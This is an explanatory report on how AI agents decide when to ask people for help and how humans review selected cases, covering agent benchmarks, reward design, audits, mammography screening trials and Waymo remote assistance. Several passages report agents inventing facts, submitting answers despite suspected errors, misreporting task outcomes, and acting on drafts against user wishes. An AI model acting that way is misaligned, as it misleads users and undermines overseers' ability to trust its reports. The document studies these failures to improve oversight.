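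| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91 | 38 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72 | 3 | 26 | 69 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64 | 2 | 31 | 61 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88 | 7 | 38 | 57 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69 | 12 | 36 | 28 | 28 |

The fall in solved tasks is very large, but it exaggerates how poor the agents' judgement was, because solving a task requires filling every gap. An agent with an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 38% of the time, which happens to match Claude's result on the database tasks. Recall is therefore a better guide to how many missing details would have gone unnoticed, and on the software tasks it was below 40% for every model.

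The annotators excluded gaps that an agent can fill with a sensible guess, though real tasks also contain many of these. The benchmark shows what agents do when they need to ask, but not how often they need to ask at work.

### Why agents don't ask

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly relied on false assumptions and asked fewer than two questions per task. In one case, GPT-5.4 Pro used a column called economic_resilience even though the documentation stated that it didn't exist in the database. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad.

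Claude sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Without the asking tool, it did this in 45% of the 20 database failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. The sample is small, but if the pattern is real, some agents fail to send a query even when they suspect an error.

The agent's software also affects how often it asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up from May, ran the tasks in complete products such as Codex and Claude Code. With standard settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The agents had built-in tools for asking questions but rarely used them, sometimes because the software discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started writing code.

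Codex did much better when Trinh and colleagues told it that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise. It solved 53% of tasks, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code solved only 12% with the same approach and 15% with the best set of instructions. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. All the tasks in these tests had missing information, so the results don't show how many pointless questions the same instructions would produce on complete tasks.

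Training can also improve asking. In *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with rewards for useful questions and penalties for useless ones. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained on one kind of task also improved on the other, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing gaps. But each test set had only 30 tasks, and all the gaps came from the same annotation process.

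### Models from later in 2026

Newer models score much higher. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard, Scale Labs lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The four models in the original study all averaged below 50 across the two kinds of task, on both Ask-F1 and tasks solved.

Progress is uneven, though. *NFTBench* (November 2026) tests agents on work with NFTs (digital ownership records on a blockchain). Ten of its 79 artificial tasks require a clarifying question. Ten of the 15 models solved at most 30% of these, while twelve solved more than 70% of the artificial tasks they could carry out directly. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76 of the 79, so it must have solved at least seven of the ten that required a question. With only ten such tasks, small differences between models mean little.

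An agent that can identify when it should ask may still not ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) presented ten models from mid-2026 with proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and let them choose between acting, asking permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. It then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest fall, from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%.

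The cause of the fall is uncertain because the two settings differed in several ways, including that only the first mentioned permission. Even so, a company that tests its agent by asking whether it would seek approval could get a badly misleading answer. Three of the models made the right choice at least 97% of the time when a written rule settled the matter. This is a reason to tell an agent exactly which actions need approval rather than tell it to use good judgement, although software should still enforce the rule.

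### How much human review does an agent need?

A company also needs to know how many cases its people will have to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. Each system answered 750 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. A typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

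The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which a clinician would review the answer. They used the other half to check whether the system and reviewers together could reliably reach 76% accuracy. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

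| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent for review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which seems optimistic given how radiologists and physicians respond to wrong suggestions. If reviewers got only 75% right, the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but the one with GPT-5.4 would not.

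Sonnet 5, the better system, had an estimated accuracy of 85.6% with review, well above the target. Subtracting the reviewers' assumed contribution implies that it was right on about 84% of the cases it did not send to them, so around 11% of all cases had wrong answers that no reviewer would have seen. If Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 27% of cases overall, as in the first half of the data, r was only about 0.6.

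A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for deciding when to ask a person. Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate the errors among those cases from the correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro output only five distinct confidence levels, and the selection method sent every case to a reviewer.

Disagreement between two models is another possible trigger. In a simulation of sorting patients' messages by urgency, *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that pairs of models disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of messages. Comparing two models can reveal a confident error by one of them, but not an error that both make.

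### How often deployed agents ask

In real use, Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic studied 500,000 sessions for its February report on agent autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures the software company Cosmic quotes from the report. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones.

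That is encouraging, because an agent that never noticed difficulty would presumably ask equally often on both. But the figures don't measure whether the questions were worth asking. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking a good question. Users interrupt only when they notice a problem, so the interruption rate doesn't capture confident errors that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

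### Asking too much

Useless questions use up attention that a reviewer needs for the important ones. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on web tasks for simulated users who often left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted.

Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't raise the average share of requirements it met, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. For tasks such as sending an email, where the original instructions were complete, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2% because the simulated user answered the compulsory question with new constraints. In most cases where the simulated users' wording lowered the score, the agent had been told a requirement and still got it wrong, which more questions wouldn't fix.

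In DelegationBench, models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most human annotators would have let them act, and acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most would have stopped. These rates are rough because the annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, but every model made both kinds of mistake.

Training rewards can push an agent to ask too little or too much. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a finished task and has a 10% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly. If nobody answers questions during training, asking earns nothing and guessing earns an average of 0.1 points, so the agent learns to guess. If a simulated user answers instantly and the agent loses no points for asking, it scores highest by asking about everything.

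Even a reward designed for good questions has to account for the time people spend answering them. Elfeki and colleagues gave their model 0.3 points for a useful question, took away 0.1 for a useless one, and added up to 1 point at the end for the share of gaps found. In a task with four gaps, a useful question is worth 0.55 points, so asking raises the model's expected score whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. That threshold may be right for a question that is quick to answer and could prevent a serious mistake, but it would annoy a programmer who gets hundreds of questions. Raising the penalty to 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

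Automatic checks can also mark an agent down for following instructions. In 11.2% of the cases where Li and colleagues' agents lost points, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped. The checker counted this as a failure because the final step was missing. An agent trained on such scores would learn to take that step, such as sending an email, against the user's instructions.

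Rewarding satisfaction instead doesn't penalize errors that users don't know about. Among other failed tasks that involved taking an action, simulated users gave an average rating of 3.47 out of 5 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and a language model supplied the ratings. Still, rewarding an agent for how users feel when they receive the work could teach it to hide mistakes and skip questions that reveal doubt. If users like to be consulted, it could equally teach the agent to ask for reassurance at every step.

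### Checking decisions the agent didn't ask about

A company that reviews only the questions its agent asks can't learn how many the agent should have asked. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the missed-support error as the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent worked alone.

The system estimates how valuable help would be and always asks when the estimate is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks with a small fixed probability, because it gets feedback only from cases where the agent receives help. When one of these random requests shows that not asking would have been harmful, the system counts it as many such cases, since most cases below the threshold go unchecked, and adjusts the threshold accordingly. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, this method asked for help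 much less often than the model did when left to decide, and it failed to ask for needed help at a similar or lower rate.

A company could audit a coding agent along the same lines. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions without asking, and software outside the agent's control picks 200 of them at random for review. If reviewers find three errors, the best estimate is 150 errors among the 10,000, though the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 430. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors in the actions they review, the estimate rises to 250. The agent shouldn't choose the sample, because it would have no reason to include actions it was wrongly sure about.

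Random audits work poorly for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of the actions an agent takes without asking is catastrophic, a company would need to audit about 30,000 of them and find no catastrophes. At three audits a day, that would take about 27 years. Actions that could destroy a database therefore still need a compulsory approval or delay.

Someone also has to check the agent's account of what it did. In the information tasks where Li and colleagues' agents lost points, 45% of final replies didn't match the outcome. An auditor who reads only the agent's summary would miss many of the errors the agent missed, so the audit has to start from the files, the sent messages and the database.

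## Do people judge better when they see only selected cases?

The earlier comparison of queries with continuous watching simply assumed that people recognise more errors when they see fewer cases. Even if an agent asks about the right decisions, the benefit of asking depends largely on whether people judge those decisions better than they would in a long stream of others.

There are good reasons to expect people to judge better when they see only selected cases. With fewer cases, they have more time for each. If the system selects well, a larger share of the cases contain errors, so checking them is more often worthwhile. Being asked also signals that a case may need care. Claude Code users reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its permission prompts, so they don't treat every question alike.

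But a system tends to hand over difficult cases, and people may find the same cases difficult. They may also read too much into the system's reported uncertainty, for instance by taking "unsure" to mean "probably not". And they can't catch errors in cases the system never shows them, even if they judge the others well.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It depends on how rare the targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been looking.

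Other researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks. Targets are probably similarly rare for reviewers of coding agents, since OpenAI's reviewing model refused about 1% of requests.

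Some of this can happen without any lapse of attention. Suppose a reviewer's impression of each item is a number that averages 0 for sound items and d′ for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should flag every item whose number is above

d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

where p is the share of items that contain an error and ln is the natural logarithm. If d′ is 2.5 and half of the items contain errors, this threshold is 1.25 and the reviewer catches 89% of the errors. If 1% contain errors, the threshold rises to about 3.1 and the same reviewer catches 28%. The reviewer is just as skilled as before, but has learned that mildly suspicious items nearly always turn out to be sound.

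Real searchers seem to adjust less than the formula implies. People who missed 7% of targets at the higher rate should miss 53% at the lower one, but Wolfe's participants missed 30%. The formula also treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is clearly wrong when a missed error leads to a deleted database and a false alarm causes a short delay.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, searchers who nearly always answer "absent" may also start to give that answer out of habit, before they have finished looking.

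The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which is consistent with people reporting targets more readily without getting better at recognizing them. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets worked no better than having two people read each scan. A good filter would instead raise the share of real errors among the items a person sees.

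### When a filter finds more errors

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain errors. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 30% of the errors finds 30. Now suppose a filter passes on only 500 outputs, which contain 80 of the errors. Errors now make up 16% of what the reviewer reads, up from 1%. If the reviewer then catches 50% of the errors in those outputs, they find 40 while reading a twentieth as many outputs.

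If the filter passes on only 30 of the errors, a reviewer who catches 50% of them finds 15, half as many as by reading everything. At that catch rate, the filter has to pass on at least 60 errors to match reading everything. With only 30 passed on, even a perfect reviewer would find no more errors than by reading everything.

Such a filter is still a big improvement if the alternative is a random sample. The reviewer finds 15 errors with the filter, whereas a random sample of 500 outputs would contain about five, and the reviewer would find one or two of them. Reading all 10,000 outputs at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, which many companies wouldn't pay for.

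The threshold formula gives a rough idea of whether the catch rate would rise that much. The table assumes a reviewer who knows how common errors are and tries to be right as often as possible.

| What the reviewer reads (invented figures) | Share with errors | d′ | Catch rate | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 outputs | 1% | 2.5 | 28% | 28 | 10 |
| 500 selected outputs, no harder than the rest | 16% | 2.5 | 72% | 58 | 12 |
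| 500 selected outputs, much harder | 16% | 1.5 | 36% | 29 | 13 |

If the selected outputs are no harder to judge than the others, the reviewer finds twice as many errors because errors are more common among them. If they are so hard that d′ falls to 1.5, that advantage disappears, although the reviewer still avoids most of the reading. Having more time for each output might restore some of the reviewer's lost ability to tell errors from correct outputs. How hard people find the selected cases therefore matters as much as how many errors the filter lets through.

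### Telling people that the system is unsure

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied people who received only the cases an AI found hard. Participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI handled 99% of the photographs and passed the rest to people. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three.

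In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 deferred photographs. With each photograph, they saw a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither. When they saw neither, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were individually right about 96% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment used different people and chose photographs so that the AI's prediction was wrong on half of them. But the deferred photographs were evidently hard for people too. On those that the AI got wrong, participants who hadn't seen its prediction did no better than chance.

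Telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Every photograph in the experiment was one the AI had deferred, so this gain came from the message and not from the choice of photographs. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

Showing the AI's prediction had the opposite effect. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. On these figures, showing the prediction helps only if the AI is right on more than 63% of the photographs it defers. It was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs in the full test set, so hiding the prediction was better. A system that deferred more readily would also defer cases on which it was usually right, so showing its prediction might help. Bondi and colleagues don't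 expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts.

A later experiment found that the message can mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause this condition alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. An AI scored each cause separately.

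Every clinician first judged three cases without the AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's scores. The others saw a version that withheld scores likely to mislead and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score, and they also withheld a few right ones to make the system more realistic. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was likely to mislead.

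| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's misleading score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have that condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't such a sign. Or the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily. People who judged the Serengeti photographs couldn't make either mistake, because they answered only one question about each photograph. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

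The cases without AI always came first, so some of the rise in missed treatments could have come from clinicians hurrying through the later ones. Experience with decision-support software may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 among the others. But the study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and they also differed in age and profession.

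These results are a problem for learning-to-defer systems, whose designers usually estimate a person's accuracy from answers given without any AI. Those estimates can be wrong if a deferral message changes how people answer. A coding agent that asks about one command in a batch of ten might cause a similar problem, if the programmer assumes the other nine are fine because the agent didn't ask about them.

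### Giving people the cases they are good at

A system can also choose cases by how well people are likely to judge them. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. Through a form of learning to defer, the system delegated the photographs that people were predicted to judge better than the AI.

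In the experiment, 196 participants each labelled 20 photographs. Those given delegated photographs were right 84.5% of the time if they knew the photographs were delegated and 83.7% of the time if they didn't. Those given photographs drawn at random from the whole test set were right 67.1% of the time.

The whole gain of 17 points could come from the choice of photographs rather than better judgement, because the system had picked ones that suited people for the third group. The two delegation groups did about equally well, which suggests that knowing about the delegation made little difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to greater confidence, because participants in the delegation groups rated their own ability higher. But participants gave those ratings after labelling the photographs, and those in the delegation groups may have felt more capable because theirs had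 been easier.

Delegating the selected photographs still improved overall accuracy. Together, the AI and the participants who knew about the delegation got 80.0% of all photographs right, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The AI would have got only 60% of the delegated photographs right. These figures imply that it delegated about one photograph in six.

The Serengeti system used the AI's own score to choose which photographs to show people, and many that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Hemmer's system could avoid giving people such photographs because it had a separate model of human mistakes. This contrast supports the idea behind learning to defer, that a system should account for the person's likely accuracy as well as its own.

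Letting people choose their own cases may work less well. In an earlier experiment that Alok Gupta co-authored, people and an AI shared a classification task. Together they outperformed the AI alone, but only when the AI delegated to people. People who delegated tried hard to follow the strategy they were given, but they judged their own ability poorly. This supports having the system pick the queries, as long as it can accurately assess what people are good at.

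### Errors that nothing points to

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, and the researchers controlled whether the agent made a mistake. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the check.

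Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%); one of the 72 tasks produced no usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A company therefore couldn't rely on reviewers' confidence to find the work that needs another review.

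A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so rarity doesn't explain these misses. Even if an excellent filter raised the share of errors from 1% to 33%, reviewers with this catch rate would still miss most of the errors it passed on. The tasks may have made people careless, though. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on a serious one.

#### Where the checking failed

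In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory check, for example by running the code again. But in 23 tasks they only repeated the supplied example or made some other general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 tasks they examined something that the task specifically required, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They missed what the evidence meant in five of those 35 tasks, and in four more they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

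One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have seen nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. The hard part was thinking of that test. Asking participants whether refunds reduce the balance, rather than only whether the code looked right, would have given them the test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could point out untested requirements, but they haven't tried it.

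The study gives some support to the idea that more time helps. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But repairing a defect also takes time, so some of the extra minutes may have gone to the repair.

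Skill also seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also improved, fixing 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They were no more likely to check, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. The improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice.

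#### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues therefore looked at whether a visible failure made people more alert afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

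The difference is large, but the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the 50% straight after it is only a modest improvement. Most of the gap comes from the six people's very poor result. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but they call the finding only suggestive.

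If this holds up, one routine success may make people relax again. A programmer who answers a query in the morning then wouldn't be noticeably more alert in the afternoon to a defect the system doesn't flag. That matters a lot for errors the system doesn't detect, and less for those it asks about, since each query is itself a warning.

### Breast screening

The largest field tests of selective human attention come from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and they find cancer in roughly five or six of every 1,000 women. Such a low rate should produce a strong low-prevalence effect.

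#### The Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists still read every scan, and the AI score mainly determined which ones got a second reader.

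The radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious spots on scans with higher scores, but the radiologists were told to read the scan before displaying the marks, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
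| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row, interval cancers, matters most for safety. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 12% fewer of them in the AI group, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end of that range is just below the limit of 20% more that the trial had set in advance, so the AI group passed.

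Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the assignment was random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so most cancers like the extra ones apparently went undiagnosed in the standard group for at least two years. Some would have surfaced later, and finding those early is valuable, but others might never have harmed anyone and still count fully towards sensitivity.

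The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from selection, because the radiologists also had the scores and the marks. The scores were partly meant to use the low-prevalence effect. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was among scans with a given score, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The radiologists didn't simply obey the AI, as they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the group with the very highest scores, despite instructions to recall all of them unless the AI was obviously wrong.

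MASAI resembles a query-based design only if the query is a request for a second opinion. In that sense it did well, since one reader with AI support was enough for more than 90% of the scans. It didn't test what happens when no person reads a scan.

#### The German study

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites and was reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use software with AI support. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used it.

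The software tagged scans that looked clearly healthy as "normal". It also had a safety net, which showed alerts only after a radiologist had judged a scan to be clear. If the software rated that scan highly suspicious, the alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and they recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the difference depends on the adjustment. It was needed because some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the AI group with easier scans. The adjustment held up when the researchers tested it in many ways, but a randomised trial like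 MASAI doesn't need one. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

The safety net is the part of either study that most resembles a query. Each alert concerned one place on one scan and came after the radiologist had formed a view. Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 scans, fewer than one in 100. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. About one alert in 11 led the radiologist to a cancer they had just overlooked, although the second reader might have found some of these anyway. The number of cancers among the 1,156 scans on which radiologists rejected the alert is still unknown.

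The "normal" tags probably changed how people read. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with this tag and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or an alert. With AI support, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" scans. Without it, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but a difference based on 45 cancers is at the edge of what chance would produce. Both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a meeting of several radiologists, so those with AI support were still checking them.

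Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of a true query-based design, in which nobody would have read the "normal" scans. It would have cut reading by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the AI group would have lost only those 20 cancers.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as well as before. About 16 in 1,000 of those scans would contain a cancer that screening finds, compared with about six in 1,000 of all scans. The low-prevalence effect suggests that this higher rate might help radiologists a little, though cancer would still be rare. But they would also be reading harder scans all day, without easy ones in between, and nobody has tested how well they would do that.

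The count of 20 also includes only the cancers that radiologists noticed. If the AI and both readers missed a cancer on a "normal" scan, it would be found only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for these after two to three years of follow-up.

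## What happens when many queries arrive at once or the answer is wrong?

A mammogram can wait until a radiologist is free, but a car in the middle of an intersection soon causes trouble if it has to wait. Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, still rely on a query-based design, in which a car that is in doubt sends a question to a person in an operations centre. The industry calls this remote assistance.

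### One question from start to finish

Suppose a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reaches a street that may be closed. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the car may request help even if it could confidently go on. Software sends the request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent reviews the situation and sends back information or a suggested path, on average within "a matter of seconds".

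The car stays in control while it waits and usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives. It can also reject the advice or postpone acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The agent then returns to a pool and takes a question from another car.

Agents don't watch the cars between questions, so the vigilance decrement should be a minor problem for them. But they answer questions for a whole shift, and the companies manage the resulting tiredness differently. Waymo lets agents log out for a break whenever they need one. May Mobility requires ten minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo measures its agents partly on handling time, which gives them a reason to hurry, though it also withdraws their certification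 when they make mistakes. None of the companies' letters includes an error rate for the agents' answers.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. If each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. Outsiders can't tell how close the agents come to that limit. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions disclosed how often its cars ask for help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

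### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

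For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections until an agent replied. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as stops at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to go and move the car, according to a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

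*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a public transport vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it thinks many more went unrecorded. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not move cars already standing at intersections.

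City dispatchers also struggled to get help from Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that had overloaded its agents during the blackout. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published enough data to reconstruct its queue, but invented figures can show how one forms. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one question every half hour, 100 questions arrive a minute. The agents are then busy 71% of the time, and cars rarely wait long.

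Then the power fails in one city. The 800 cars there each reach a dark signal every four minutes and request confirmation at half of these signals, which adds 100 questions a minute. The agents now receive 200 questions a minute but can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 60 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 51 seconds |
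| 5 | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
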